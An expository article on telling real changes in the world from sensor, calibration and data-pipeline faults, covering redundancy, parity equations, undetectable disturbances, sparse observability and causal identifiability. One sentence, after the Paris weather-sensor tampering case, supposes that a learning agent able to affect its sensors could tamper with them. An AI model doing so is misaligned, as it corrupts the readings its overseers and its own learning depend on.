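# Telling changes in the world from changes in one's own sensors

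## The question and the terms needed to state it

Animals, weather services, robots and trained statistical models all learn about the world through instruments of some kind, and eventually the readings shift. The learner should revise its picture of the world if the world has changed, but keep that picture and repair or discount the instrument if the instrument has changed instead.

Thermometer A hangs in a room. Yesterday it read 20 °C and today it reads 23 °C. The room may have warmed by three degrees, or it may still be at 20 °C and the thermometer may have acquired an offset, a constant error, of three degrees. Both explanations fit the readings exactly, and so does any mixture of them, such as a room at 21 °C with an offset of two degrees. Reading A more often does not help distinguish them, because a lasting offset shifts every reading by the same amount.

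Suppose thermometer B has hung beside A all along, read 20 yesterday and still reads 20. At least one thermometer must now be wrong, which we could not have known from A alone, but we can't tell which. The room may have stayed at 20 while A began to read too high, or it may have warmed to 23 while B stuck at 20, and each explanation requires exactly one faulty thermometer.

Thermometer C also read 20 on both days, which is evidence that A is faulty. If the room stayed at 20, only A has failed. If the room warmed to 23, both B and C have failed, and by the same amount. If each thermometer fails on one day in a thousand, independently of the others, then B and C fail together on one day in a million. A faulty A is therefore more likely, unless a steady room was itself very unlikely. This conclusion depends on the failures being independent. Three thermometers from one bad batch can drift together,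 and then the majority is wrong.

The US Climate Reference Network, a set of weather stations built to track long-term temperature, works on this principle. Each station has three independent thermometers, from which NOAA, the US agency that runs the network, derives one official hourly temperature. Palecki explains in *U.S. Climate Reference Network Temperature Record* (2012) that with only two thermometers, staff sometimes cannot tell which is defective without bringing a calibration standard to the site. When one of three is defective, the other two agree to within 0.3 °C and the bad one differs from both. In one case a sensor began to read 1.5 °C too warm, a fault that can be found almost immediately by comparing the station's thermometers in pairs. Palecki estimates that finding such a shift by comparing stations miles apart could take years, if it were found at all. Technicians also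 replace one of the three thermometers every year to guard against all three drifting together.

Even good thermometers placed side by side do not measure exactly the same air. *Quality Control of Data from the US Climate Reference Network*, by Goodge, Sun and colleagues, reports that all three thermometers at a site agreed to within 0.3 °C in 98 per cent of hourly observations over a year. Larger differences occurred at almost every site, most often in calm air during the first hour or two after sunrise, although the thermometers' shields were only about a metre apart. The staff first suspected the sensors, but they examined those at two sites for contamination and found no significant difference, so the air temperature itself had probably differed between the shields. They now investigate a disagreement only after it has lasted three hours.

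### Notation

Write *s* for the state of the world, *a* for an action and *s′* for the state that follows. The world moves, and the learner receives a reading *o*, according to

*s′ = f(s, a)* and *o = g(s; c)*.

The letter *c* is the condition of the observation channel, which is everything between the world's state *s* and the number the learner receives: the sensor, mounting, wiring and software. A world change alters *s* or the rule *f* by which the world behaves. For example, opening a window changes *s*, the room's temperature, and insulating the walls changes *f*, how the room responds to the heater. A channel change alters *c*, so the same state produces a different reading.

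For thermometer A, *g* is *s + c*, with *c* = 0 when the instrument is working properly. Today's reading gives 23 = *s + c*, one equation with two unknowns. Thermometers B and C each add an equation, but each also adds its own unknown offset, so three thermometers give three equations in four unknowns. However many thermometers we add, there is always one more unknown than there are equations. Solving for *s* therefore requires an assumption, for instance that few instruments fail at once.

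Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the available data determine it uniquely under stated assumptions. The room's temperature is not identifiable from A alone. In *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, Klymenko (2026) proves more generally that one cannot distinguish a level shift in the world from an equal step in a sensor's offset using that sensor's readings alone.

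A surprising reading can also arise when neither the world nor the channel has changed. Suppose the learner had never measured the corner by the radiator, and its model predicted a temperature of 20 there. A working thermometer placed there reads 23, as it would have on any other day. This is model error, meaning that the prediction was never accurate. Alippi, Ntalampiras and Roveri, in *A Cognitive Fault Diagnosis System for Distributed Sensor Networks*, call it model bias and criticize other fault-diagnosis systems for generally treating it as negligible, an assumption that does not hold in many applications.

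People can also blame the model when a sensor is at fault. *Detecting Explanatory Insufficiency in Learned Representations* (2026) describes a hypothetical model whose errors rise gradually after someone replaces a sensor. The errors persist and follow a pattern, as they would if the model no longer fit the world. Recalibration then reveals a constant offset in the new sensor. Correcting the offset returns the errors to their old distribution, and the model needs no revision.

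### How channels go wrong

A sensor fault is an unintended channel change located in the sensor. *Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications*, by Balaban, Saxena and colleagues, gives short equations for the common faults and traces the faults to physical causes. *Sensor Faults*, by Sharma, Golubchik and Govindan, describes cases from deployed sensor networks.

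| Fault | Reading when the true value is *s* | Example | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | *s + b* | A thermocouple's bond to a hot surface degrades, so its tip sits cooler than the surface and reads low | Balaban and colleagues |
| Drift | *s + b(t)*, with *b* changing over time | Long exposure to heat shifts a resistance thermometer by up to several degrees a year | Balaban and colleagues |
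| Gain | *k · s* | A cracked crystal in an accelerometer multiplies every vibration by the wrong factor | Balaban and colleagues |
| Frozen value | a constant | A faulty converter board leaves a lake sensor stuck at four to five times the true chlorophyll level | Sharma and colleagues |
| Added noise | *s* plus a larger random error | An accelerometer's readings scatter more widely once its supply falls below five volts | Sharma and colleagues |

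Authors use the names of faults differently. Balaban and colleagues use "noise fault" to mean that a sensor outputs only noise. *Tureis* (2026), on sensors in smart homes, uses the term for unusually high variance, much as Sharma and colleagues do.

Some of these faults are far easier to notice than others. A frozen thermometer looks wrong within hours, because the temperature of a real room keeps changing slightly. An offset thermometer still shows the warm afternoon and the cool night, but three degrees too high. Sharma and colleagues considered it an open problem to detect such calibration faults without true values or a model of what the sensor should read.

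The last part of the channel is the input pipeline, the software that collects, converts and delivers the data. Suppose a building's software has always delivered temperatures in Fahrenheit and an update switches it to Celsius. The reading for a room at 20 °C used to arrive as 68 and now arrives as 20, which a model built on the old data treats as 20 °F, nearly 7 °C below freezing. In the notation, *g* has changed from 1.8*s* + 32 to *s*, so both the gain and the offset have changed although every sensor still works. Checking against thermometers B and C doesn't help if they report through the same software, because all three readings drop by 48 at once. Klymenko separates this kind of corruption from instrument faults because the remedies differ. A technician can service a sensor, but a corrupted data path needs its own repair, and operators should distrust the data that came through it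 while it was corrupted.

Some channel changes are deliberate. In April 2026 a weather sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport recorded an unusual spike, and an anonymous bettor who had staked $119 on a warm day in Paris made a $21,398 profit. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that an analysis by the firm Bubblemaps found no such spike at any other station in the area. The French weather service filed a complaint of tampering after technicians examined the data and inspected the station, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Weather watchers suspected that someone had heated the sensor with a lighter or a hairdryer.

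If they were right, the thermometer accurately measured the air touching it. The episode counts as a channel change only because the thermometer was meant to measure the temperature at the airport, so the boundary between the world and the channel depends on what one is trying to measure. A learning agent whose actions can affect *c* could interfere with its own sensors as someone may have interfered with the thermometer in Paris.

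### The two mistakes

One mistake is to learn from a broken sensor's readings as if they were accurate. Suppose thermometer A reads three degrees too high and controls a thermostat set to 20. The system cools the room to 17, where A reads 20. From then on, A's readings look normal.

The other mistake is to dismiss a real change as a fault. Suppose the room really is at 23 because a machine in it is overheating, and a technician "corrects" the thermometer by three degrees. This removes the warning and, worse, gives an accurate thermometer a real offset, so every later reading will be three degrees too low. Klymenko notes that when people in industrial plants confuse the causes, technicians go to sensors that are working, operators react to process changes that never happened, or true events are discarded.

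Guarding against one mistake tends to make the other more likely. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) warns that a detector will keep raising false alarms if it isn't updated after a real change in operating conditions. The paper proposes suspending the alarms and retraining the detector on data from the new conditions. This is sensible if the process changed, but if a sensor developed a fault instead, retraining teaches the detector to treat the fault as normal, and suppresses the alarm that might have exposed it.

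Strict limits on plausible readings carry the opposite risk, that of rejecting a correct reading. A solar sensor at a Climate Reference Network station near Elgin, Arizona, once recorded far more radiation than the latitude and season should allow. A reviewer with only that number could reasonably have thrown it out. But Goodge and colleagues report that a second sensor at the site confirmed the value, and that archived webcam pictures showed a bank of cloud, which had scattered about 150 extra watts per square metre onto the instrument.

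Acting only partly on a diagnosis limits the harm if it is wrong. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) describes a system for process plants, where models estimate quantities, such as concentration, that nobody measures continuously. The system uses shift logs, maintenance records and a few process signals to estimate whether the current error more probably comes from the measurement or from the process. It then applies a bounded correction, which it makes smaller when the records are unclear or the signals conflict. As a result, the correction may be too small when the process has really changed by a large amount.

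### Redundancy and residuals

Redundancy means having more than one source of information on the same quantity. Duplicate sensors such as B and C provide physical redundancy, while known relations between different quantities provide analytical redundancy. For example, a house is unlikely to warm by three degrees overnight if the heating is off and it is freezing outside, so a reading that shows such a rise is suspect even without a second thermometer. Balaban and colleagues point out that weight, cost and space often rule out duplicate sensors in aerospace, so much of the redundancy there has to be analytical.

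A residual is the difference between a sensor's reading and the value predicted by a model or other sensors. If thermometer A reads 23 degrees and the prediction is 20, the residual is 3 degrees. Whether that is large depends on how much the residuals usually vary. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, describes the standard check. For one sensor, it divides the square of the residual by the residual's expected variance. If residuals normally have a standard deviation of half a degree, the result is (3 / 0.5)² = 36. A healthy sensor with normally distributed errors averages 1 on this scale and exceeds 6.6 about one time in a hundred. One extreme value is grounds for rejecting the reading, while a slow rise in a sensor's average on this scale suggests that the sensor is degrading. The textbook then suggests either giving the sensor less weight or estimating its offset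 as another unknown.

Both responses assume that the sensor is at fault, but the residual is 3 whether the room has warmed, the thermometer has an offset or the model was always wrong about the corner by the radiator. In *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems*, Chow and Willsky divide fault detection into two stages, computing residuals and then deciding what they mean. They argue that designing the residuals carefully can make a system robust.

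A simulation by Klymenko shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. Given one stream of readings from a simulated tank or heated vessel, the method attributed only 2 of 207 detected sensor drifts to the instrument and mistook most of the others for changes in the process. Klymenko then added a second channel that measured how fast the quantity was changing, which a drifting offset in the first sensor could not affect. With this channel, the method attributed 198 of 213 correctly. Klymenko designed both the faults and the detector, which probably made the totals look better, but it is hard to explain so large a gap that way.

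Each added source can also fail. Climate Reference Network stations count the rotations of the fans that ventilate their thermometers, because a thermometer's shield heats up in the sun when its fan stops. One station reported a stopped fan on a sunny day with little wind, but the thermometer in that shield agreed with the station's other two. The fan was running normally, and Goodge and colleagues trace the false report to a bad connection between the rotation counter and the data logger.

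### Kinds of evidence

A proof can establish that no method separates two explanations, but only under the proof's own assumptions. In an experiment, the cause is known because the experimenter introduced the fault, but an artificial fault may not resemble a natural one. Balaban and colleagues found few recorded sensor faults to copy, so they added simulated ones to data from a real actuator. Data from deployed systems show how often faults occur, and the rates vary widely. Sharma and colleagues found faults in less than 0.01 per cent of samples in one six-month data set and in close to 20 per cent of samples in another that ran for three months. Without true values to compare against, a "fault" in such data is only a departure from what the analyst expected. Accident investigators can often work out the cause from wreckage, logs and witnesses that nobody could consult at the time. But they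 see only the cases that went badly, so their reports are of little use for estimating how often people and machines get the diagnosis right.

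## What can be proved about telling faults from events in a known system

Suppose the learner knows how its world behaves, for example how fast a room cools and how much warmth its heater adds. It can then check each new reading against earlier readings as well as against other sensors. Control engineers usually describe such a system with two linear equations:

*x′ = Ax + Bu* and *y = Cx + e*.

The state of the world one step from now is *x′* = *Ax* + *Bu* + *d*, and the current list of sensor readings is *y* = *Cx* + *e*. Here *x* is the current state and *u* is the learner's known action. The matrix *A* carries the current state over into the next, *B* converts the action into its effect on the state, and *C* converts the state into readings. The disturbance *d* represents an unforeseen event in the world, such as someone opening a window. The error *e* represents sensor faults and is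 zero for every healthy sensor. The question is when the readings reveal which of the two, *d* or *e*, is present.

### Residuals and their patterns

Take a room that keeps half its warmth from one hour to the next while it is 0 °C outside and the heater adds 10 degrees an hour. Its temperature follows *x′ = 0.5x + 10 + d*, so it stays at 20 °C if nothing disturbs it. From thermometer A's new reading, subtract half the previous reading and the heater's 10 degrees:

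*r = y′ − 0.5y − 10 = d + e′ − 0.5e*.

The temperature *x* has cancelled out, so we can calculate this residual without knowing *x*. Engineers call such a combination of readings and known actions a parity equation. It equals zero as long as there is no disturbance and no sensor error. Thermometer B has a parity equation of the same form, and subtracting B's reading from A's gives another.

| What happens | Residual of A | Residual of B | A minus B |
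|---|---|---|---|
| A acquires a lasting offset of 3 degrees | 3, then 1.5 every hour | 0 | 3 |
| B acquires a lasting offset of 3 degrees | 0 | 3, then 1.5 every hour | −3 |
| A burst of heat warms the room by 3 degrees | 3, then 0 | 3, then 0 | 3 − 3 = 0 |

With the model, we can tell which of two disagreeing thermometers is wrong, because we can check both readings against the cooling rate. But the table is reliable only if one thing goes wrong at a time. If some unknown source warmed the room to 23 °C and held it there just as B acquired an offset of −3 degrees, the readings would match the table's first row exactly.

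The same cancellation works in larger systems. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, stack the readings from several steps into one list *Y*. After they subtract the known effect of the actions, *Y = Ox + E*, where *O* stacks *C*, *CA*, *CA²* and so on, and *E* lists the sensor errors. Multiplying by any matrix *W* for which *WO* = 0 gives *WY = WE*, whatever the state was. For two successive readings of thermometer A, *O* is the column (1, 0.5) and *W* is the row (−0.5, 1), which gives the parity equation above. Chow and Willsky call the space of rows that cancel *O* the parity space.

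Another way to produce residuals is to use an observer, which is a copy of the model that runs alongside the real system, predicts each reading and corrects its estimate of the state by some fraction of the error. *Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* (2025) describes a bank of observers, one for each fault, in which each observer responds to its own fault and to none of the others. *Structural Systems Theory* (2020) calls this pattern diagonal. It makes diagnosis easy even when several faults occur together, but it is hard to achieve, because an observer that is unaffected by a fault in one sensor cannot use that sensor at all. An observer that responded to events in the room but not to faults in either A or B would have no readings left. Any guarantee therefore has to limit how many sensors fail at once.

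Fault detection also tends to treat changes in the world as disturbances to be removed. The *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) calls for residuals that stay near zero when there are no faults, and for designs that cancel the effect of disturbances. This suits a technician looking for broken equipment, but a learner also needs residuals that respond to disturbances, because it may have to learn about them.

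### Disturbances that leave no trace

Some events produce no residual in any parity equation or observer, and *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) identifies exactly which ones. The paper is about attacks, but its mathematics covers anything that adds a term to either of the system's equations. *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2011) represents a failed sensor, a lost power line and a change in demand as added terms in the same model.

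A disturbance is undetectable if the undisturbed system, started from some other state, could have produced the same readings. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when the disturbance excites only the system's zero dynamics. These are motions of the state that a disturbance can sustain while every sensor reads zero.

Suppose a hidden heat source of strength *d* warms two parts of a machine, which are *x₁* and *x₂* degrees above their surroundings. The first part's temperature changes at the rate −*x₁* + *d* and the second's at −2*x₂* + *d*. The only sensor reports *y* = *x₁* − 2*x₂*. If *d* = 1 and the parts are 1 and 0.5 degrees above their surroundings, both temperatures stay constant and the sensor keeps reading zero. It also keeps reading zero if there is no heat source and both parts are at the temperature of their surroundings. A source forty times as strong would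 hold the parts at 40 and 20 degrees above their surroundings, and the sensor would still read zero.

If the source of strength 1 switches on while the machine is cold, the reading dips to −0.25 before it returns to zero. Someone who knew that the machine had been cold could detect the source from this dip, but someone who began watching when the source switched on could not, because an undisturbed machine whose parts started 1 and 0.5 degrees below their surroundings would produce the same dip.

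Engineers can check for such blind spots in advance. Let *F* describe how the disturbance enters the state. A disturbance can go undetected exactly when, for some number *λ*, possibly complex, there is a nonzero state *x* and a strength *g* such that

*(λI − A)x = Fg* and *Cx* = 0.

*λ* gives the rate at which the hidden motion grows or fades, and in the machine it is 0 because the motion is constant. If the equations have no such solution, every disturbance that enters through *F* is detectable. Adding a second sensor that measures *x₁* directly would make this true of the machine, because both sensors can read zero only if *x₁* = 0, and then *x₂* = 0 as well.

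Pasqualetti and colleagues show that a monitor that compares only readings taken at the same moment can detect neither disturbances to the state nor sensor errors that together imitate a possible state. In a standard 14-node test model of a power grid, as few as four corrupted readings can get past such a monitor. The researchers report that a monitor that uses the grid's dynamics always detects corrupted readings in this model if it has an exact measurement of at least one voltage or rotor angle. Adding a known test signal can expose replayed readings, but it does not make the undetectable disturbances detectable.

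Finding the cause of a fault is harder than detecting that something is wrong. Two explanations are indistinguishable when the difference between them is undetectable. If each explanation involves up to *k* faulty components, the difference can involve up to 2*k*. Pasqualetti and colleagues therefore find that one can always identify *k* faulty components only if every disturbance involving up to 2*k* components is detectable.

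### How many sensors can fail

The same doubling determines how many bad sensors a system can tolerate. A system is observable if its readings over enough steps determine its state. It is *s*-sparse observable if the state can still be recovered after removing any *s* sensors. Shoukry and Tabuada use this definition, but papers differ, sometimes within one research group. *Secure State Estimation* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) uses the number for how many sensors are enough to recover the state, rather than how many can be removed.

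Shoukry and Tabuada prove that one can recover the state despite arbitrary errors in up to *k* unknown sensors exactly when the system is 2*k*-sparse observable. To see why this condition is sufficient, suppose two different states both fit the readings, each with at most *k* faulty sensors. At most 2*k* sensors are faulty under one explanation or the other. The remaining sensors are healthy under both, so both states must produce the same readings there. If the system is 2*k*-sparse observable, those readings determine the state, so the two states cannot differ.

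Conversely, suppose that removing some 2*k* sensors leaves two states that the remaining sensors cannot distinguish. Let half of the removed sensors read as they would in one state and half as they would in the other. Both states are then consistent with all the readings if *k* sensors are faulty, so no method can determine which state is the true one.

*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) describes a case of this with five sensors. We can illustrate it with five thermometers placed one metre apart along a rod. The temperature is *a* at the first thermometer and rises by *b* degrees per metre, so healthy thermometers read *a*, *a + b*, *a + 2b*, *a + 3b* and *a + 4b*. Any two of these readings determine *a* and *b*, so we can lose any three thermometers, and the system is 3-sparse observable. Tolerating two faults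 would require it to be 4-sparse observable.

Now the thermometers read 0, 0, 0, 3 and 4. The whole rod may be at 0 degrees, with thermometers 4 and 5 faulty. Or the temperature may rise by one degree per metre, so that the correct readings are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and thermometers 2 and 3 are faulty. Each explanation needs exactly two faults, and reading the thermometers again won't help if the rod and the faults stay the same. A healthy sixth thermometer, one metre further along, would show which explanation is right by reading either 0 or 5. Even if we don't know that the sixth is healthy, six thermometers are enough to handle any two faults, because after losing four we would still have two.

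Mishra and colleagues compare this with error-correcting codes, which add redundant symbols to a message so that the receiver can repair damage. On the five-thermometer rod, any two different states produce readings that differ on at least four thermometers. We can therefore detect that something is wrong with up to three faults, because they cannot turn one consistent set of readings into another. But we can be sure of correcting only one fault, because after two the readings may be equally close to those of two different states.

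The theorem also implies that recovery is impossible in general once half the sensors are faulty, because if *k* is half the number of sensors, removing 2*k* leaves none. For example, if two of four thermometers in one room read 20 and the other two read 23, the readings alone can't show which pair is faulty. *Sparsity in control problems* (2026), a survey, still gives 2*s*-sparse observability as the exact condition for *s* faulty sensors. Many systems tolerate fewer faults, such as the rod, where two faulty thermometers out of five were too many.

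An event in the world can also coincide with a sensor fault. In *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks*, Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues (2019) consider a system in which up to *r* inputs are unknown and up to *s* sensors are faulty. They prove that the state can be recovered if and only if, whichever 2*s* sensors are removed, the rest still determine it even when any 2*r* inputs are unknown. Fewer than half of the sensors can therefore be faulty, but in some systems every input can be unknown. Thermometers A, B and C in one room meet the condition for one faulty thermometer and any disturbance to the room, because any one working thermometer gives the temperature directly.

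Finding the faulty sensors can be slow even when the answer is unique. Mishra and colleagues simulated a random system with five sensors and corrupted two. They ran a Kalman filter, an observer that weights readings according to their noise, on each of the ten possible sets of three sensors. Only the filter that used the three good sensors passed the residual test. With 15 sensors and five faults, there are 3,003 sets to try. The researchers cut the search time about tenfold at that size by working out, from each failed set, a smaller set of sensors that could not all be healthy, and skipping every other set that contained it. For systems that meet a stricter condition than 2*s*-sparse observability, *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) describes a shortcut that splits the state into parts and settles each part by a vote among the sensors.

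### A reported recovery beyond half

Liu (2025), in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, reports recovering the state with half or more of the sensors corrupted, and calls the earlier conditions conservative. The paper's basic theorem requires only *s*-sparse observability when up to *s* sensors are faulty. Liu discards each possible set of *s* sensors in turn and calculates a state from the rest. One of these sets contains all the faulty sensors, so the true state is on the resulting list. But the theorem gives no way to identify it, and Liu concedes that this is impossible if only one entry on the list is correct.

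One of Liu's examples amounts to an object moving along a line at two units per step. Each of three sensors measures a different combination of position and velocity, and two of them have constant offsets. The three entries in the list all have the correct velocity, but they put the object at positions 1 (the true position), 4 and 3.

Liu adds conditions for choosing from such a list. One method requires (*s* + 1)-sparse observability and at least *s* + 2 sensors. It discards *s* + 1 sensors at a time, so that the true state appears on the list more than once, and then looks for matching entries. This works unless the errors make as many entries agree on one wrong state as on the true one. The other keeps only the entries that still satisfy *x′ = Ax + Bu* at later steps, and it works if every wrong entry eventually violates it.

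Both conditions held in Liu's simulations. In one simulation, four of six sensors had large errors that followed unrelated patterns. Two of the six entries matched and gave the true state. When five of the six sensors were faulty, the method that checks the equation still recovered the state from the one good sensor.

Liu argues that an attacker would find it very hard to defeat these methods, but ordinary faults can defeat them by accident. In the example of the moving object, the offsets never change, so the wrong positions 4 and 3 advance by two units per step, as the true position does, and all three entries always satisfy the equation. Under Liu's counting rule, matching entries are certain to reveal the state if the entries guaranteed to be correct outnumber all the others. This never happens once half the sensors are faulty, so the limit at half still holds for arbitrary errors. Liu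 shows that recovery can succeed beyond that limit when the errors happen not to agree on a wrong state.

Other researchers accept that the answer may not be unique and calculate every state that fits. *Secure Set-based State Estimation for Safety-Critical Applications under Adversarial Attacks on Sensors* (2023) returns regions that may contain the true state, even with more than half the sensors corrupted. In *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024), the plausible states form a collection of points, lines, planes or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and the controller looks for actions that are safe for all of them. On the rod, the action would have to be safe whether the far end is at 0 or 4 degrees. Such an action may not exist. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) guarantees one under 2*s*-sparse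 observability, which leaves a single state, but reports that under *s*-sparse observability alone it is generally difficult to check beforehand whether one exists.

### What the theorems assume

The exact results assume readings without noise. Two healthy thermometers in the same room then agree perfectly, so any difference proves a fault. With noise, healthy thermometers disagree too, so Mishra and colleagues average residuals over a long period. Given enough readings, their estimate is very likely to be about as accurate as one from the least informative set of healthy sensors that the faults could have left. But their test is designed to detect faults that make the estimate noticeably worse, so a sensor with a small fault can pass. Noise also makes diagnosis probabilistic. Gustafsson's *Residual generation for diagnosis of additive faults in linear systems* shows how to design parity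 equations that let one calculate the probability of a wrong diagnosis.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), on learned controllers for radio networks, credits Pajic and colleagues with extending the recovery guarantee to noise and modelling error. It also warns that a safety guarantee that rests on the estimate can fail abruptly even when the estimate gets worse gradually.

The theorems assume a known maximum number of faulty sensors. Unlike the probability argument for three thermometers, they don't require faults to be independent, but a shared cause, such as a software update that changes every thermometer's units, can easily make more sensors faulty than the maximum allows. They also assume that the same sensors stay faulty throughout the period studied. If one thermometer fails in the morning and another in the afternoon, both count towards the maximum for that day.

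Finally, the learner must know the system's dynamics. Even a correct model gives weaker guarantees when the system is nonlinear. *Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning* (2026) gives only local conditions for separating faults, because it uses a linear approximation around the system's current operation. The model may also be wrong. Suppose the room keeps 0.6 of its warmth each hour instead of the model's 0.5. It settles at 25 °C, and the parity equations for A and B both give 2.5 every hour. The readings would be the same if the room kept half its warmth and a new heat source added 2.5 degrees an hour, or if its insulation had improved. The learner can still conclude that A and B agree, since that comparison does not use the cooling rate, but it can't tell from these readings whether the room has changed or the model was wrong from the start.

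## What causal models add when the system is not known

A learner that doesn't know how its world behaves can't use parity equations, because it has no cooling rate to check its readings against. It may have only two sets of readings, one from before some date and one from after. Each reading is *X = m(L)*, where *L* is the hidden state of the world and *m* is the measuring process. *L* varies between readings, so it has a distribution. The learner needs to work out whether *m* or the distribution of *L* has changed, without knowing either.

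### The relabelling ambiguity

We can describe the world by *h(L)* instead of *L*, where *h* is any invertible function. If the measuring process undoes *h* before applying *m*, every reading stays the same, because *m(h⁻¹(h(L))) = m(L)*. The two descriptions therefore fit any amount of data equally well.

Suppose thermometer A's readings used to follow a normal distribution with a mean of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 1 degree. Now the mean is 23 and the standard deviation is still 1. The room's temperature *L* may now average 23, with *m(L) = L*, or it may still average 20, with *m(L) = L + 3*. The relabelling *h(L) = L − 3* turns the first explanation into the second. Both imply exactly the same distribution of readings, so checking the spread or the extremes as well as the average doesn't help to distinguish them.

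Some relabellings don't change the distribution. If *L* is normal with a mean of 20, then 40 − *L* has the same distribution. A faulty thermometer that reported 40 − *L* would show 18 in a room at 22, but a histogram of its readings would match a working thermometer's. Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, use a mirror image like this to illustrate the problem, and report that such relabellings exist for all continuous distributions under mild conditions. This causes errors in software that learns to convert one kind of image into another by matching distributions. When the task was to rotate handwritten digits, several existing methods turned a 7 into a rotated picture of a different digit.

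Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, prove that a relabelling remains possible exactly when it converts one measuring process the model allows into another and also converts one allowed distribution of *L* into another. Thermometer A's three-degree shift meets both conditions if we allow offsets in the thermometer and changes in the room's average temperature. We can exclude the shift by ruling out offsets or by holding the distribution of the room's temperature fixed, but we can't tell from the readings which of these to do.

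### Assumptions that break the tie

If few things change at once, the simplest explanation is likely to be right, which is why we could trust thermometers B and C over A. *Feature Shift Localization Network* (Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning by defining the corrupted variables as the smallest set whose removal makes the old and new data follow the same distribution. This assumes that the data would have matched without the corruption, so the definition also counts a real draught beside thermometer A as corruption. Barrabés and colleagues concede that if every variable shifts, nobody can determine whether the difference is natural, and even a warmer room with three working thermometers produces that pattern. *Adversarial Learning for Feature Shift Detection and Correction* (2023) also requires more clean variables than corrupted ones.

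Several channels that measure the same *L* can provide more information than a vote does. Suppose each thermometer *i* reads *kᵢL* plus its own independent noise, where *kᵢ* is its gain. The covariance between thermometers *i* and *j*, which measures how far they vary together, is then *kᵢkⱼv*, where *v* is the variance of the room's temperature. If A's gain doubles, its covariances with B and C double, while the covariance between B and C stays the same. If the room's temperature starts to vary twice as widely, *v* and all three covariances quadruple. We can therefore tell these two changes apart, but we can't use the covariances to tell the wider temperature variation from a doubling of all three gains, which also quadruples them.

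This calculation assumes that the thermometers are "pure children" of *L*, meaning that no other hidden variable affects them. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), a survey, describes how pure children supply distinct measurements of one hidden source. The assumption fails if, for example, sunlight warms the casings of A and B but not C.

*Unpaired Multi-Domain Causal Representation Learning* (2023) shows how to find which hidden variables several sets of instruments share, even when each set has recorded different occasions. The result covers linear measuring processes. According to the survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), it also needs error distributions that are asymmetric and differ from one another. The theorem sets each error's variance to one by convention, which leaves the absolute scale open, so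 doubling every instrument's gain looks the same as doubling the spread in the world.

A quantity known to be stable gives a more direct check. If thermometer A reads 3 in a bath of melting ice, it has an offset of three degrees, whether or not the room's temperature has changed. Shrestha and colleagues prove a related result for two data sets that differ only in the map between them. Their result requires one pair of matching examples, such as one room temperature recorded through both the old and new channels. For the thermometer, the only continuous invertible maps that take the old distribution to the new one are *x* + 3 and 43 − *x*. If an old reading of 21 corresponds to a new reading of 24, the map must be *x* + 3. Only a pair taken at exactly 20 would fail to distinguish the two maps, since both give 23 there.

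For data with many dimensions, the theorem also assumes that each input affects only some of the outputs, in a pattern that lets one separate the inputs' effects. Shrestha and colleagues find that up to ten pairs usually give sensible results for images of 128 by 128 pixels.

Known distributions can do the same. Suppose we know that the room averages 20 °C by day and 15 °C by night, both with a standard deviation of 1. The mirror 40 − *L* leaves the daytime distribution unchanged but moves the night-time average to 25, so we can rule it out. Xi and Bloem-Reddy prove that fixing the hidden distributions in suitably different environments can remove every remaining relabelling, even for a very flexible measuring process.

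An imperfect proxy is enough if we know its error rates. For example, a window sensor might report "open" 90 per cent of the time when the window is open and 10 per cent of the time when it is closed. If the window is open a fraction *p* of the time, the share of "open" reports is 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*). A rise in that share from 18 to 34 per cent means that *p* has risen from 0.1 to 0.3, but only if the error rates are still correct. The share would also rise to 34 per cent if *p* stayed at 0.1 and the rate of false "open" reports rose from 10 to about 28 per cent.

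Interventions help to the extent that we know what they do. If a heater adds exactly five degrees to the room, a thermometer with the wrong gain will show a different rise. A thermometer with an offset will still show a rise of five, so we have to bring the room to a known temperature to find the offset.

### What theorems about environments and interventions hold fixed

Researchers in causal representation learning try to recover hidden variables, and the causal relations between them, from readings such as pixels. Many of their theorems use data from several environments in which the hidden variables behave differently. As *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* summarizes, these differences can identify the hidden variables if the model restricts which mechanisms and which aspects of the measuring process may change.

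*Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) allows *m* to be any smooth invertible function. Several hidden mechanisms may change at once, and the learner need not know which. One version of the theorem assumes that each hidden variable is a function of its causes plus Gaussian noise. If the environments also differ enough, the data determine the whole causal graph, the diagram of which variable directly affects which. Each recovered variable may still be mixed with some of its direct causes. Earlier results for such general environments either required *m* to be linear or could not recover all the causal directions.

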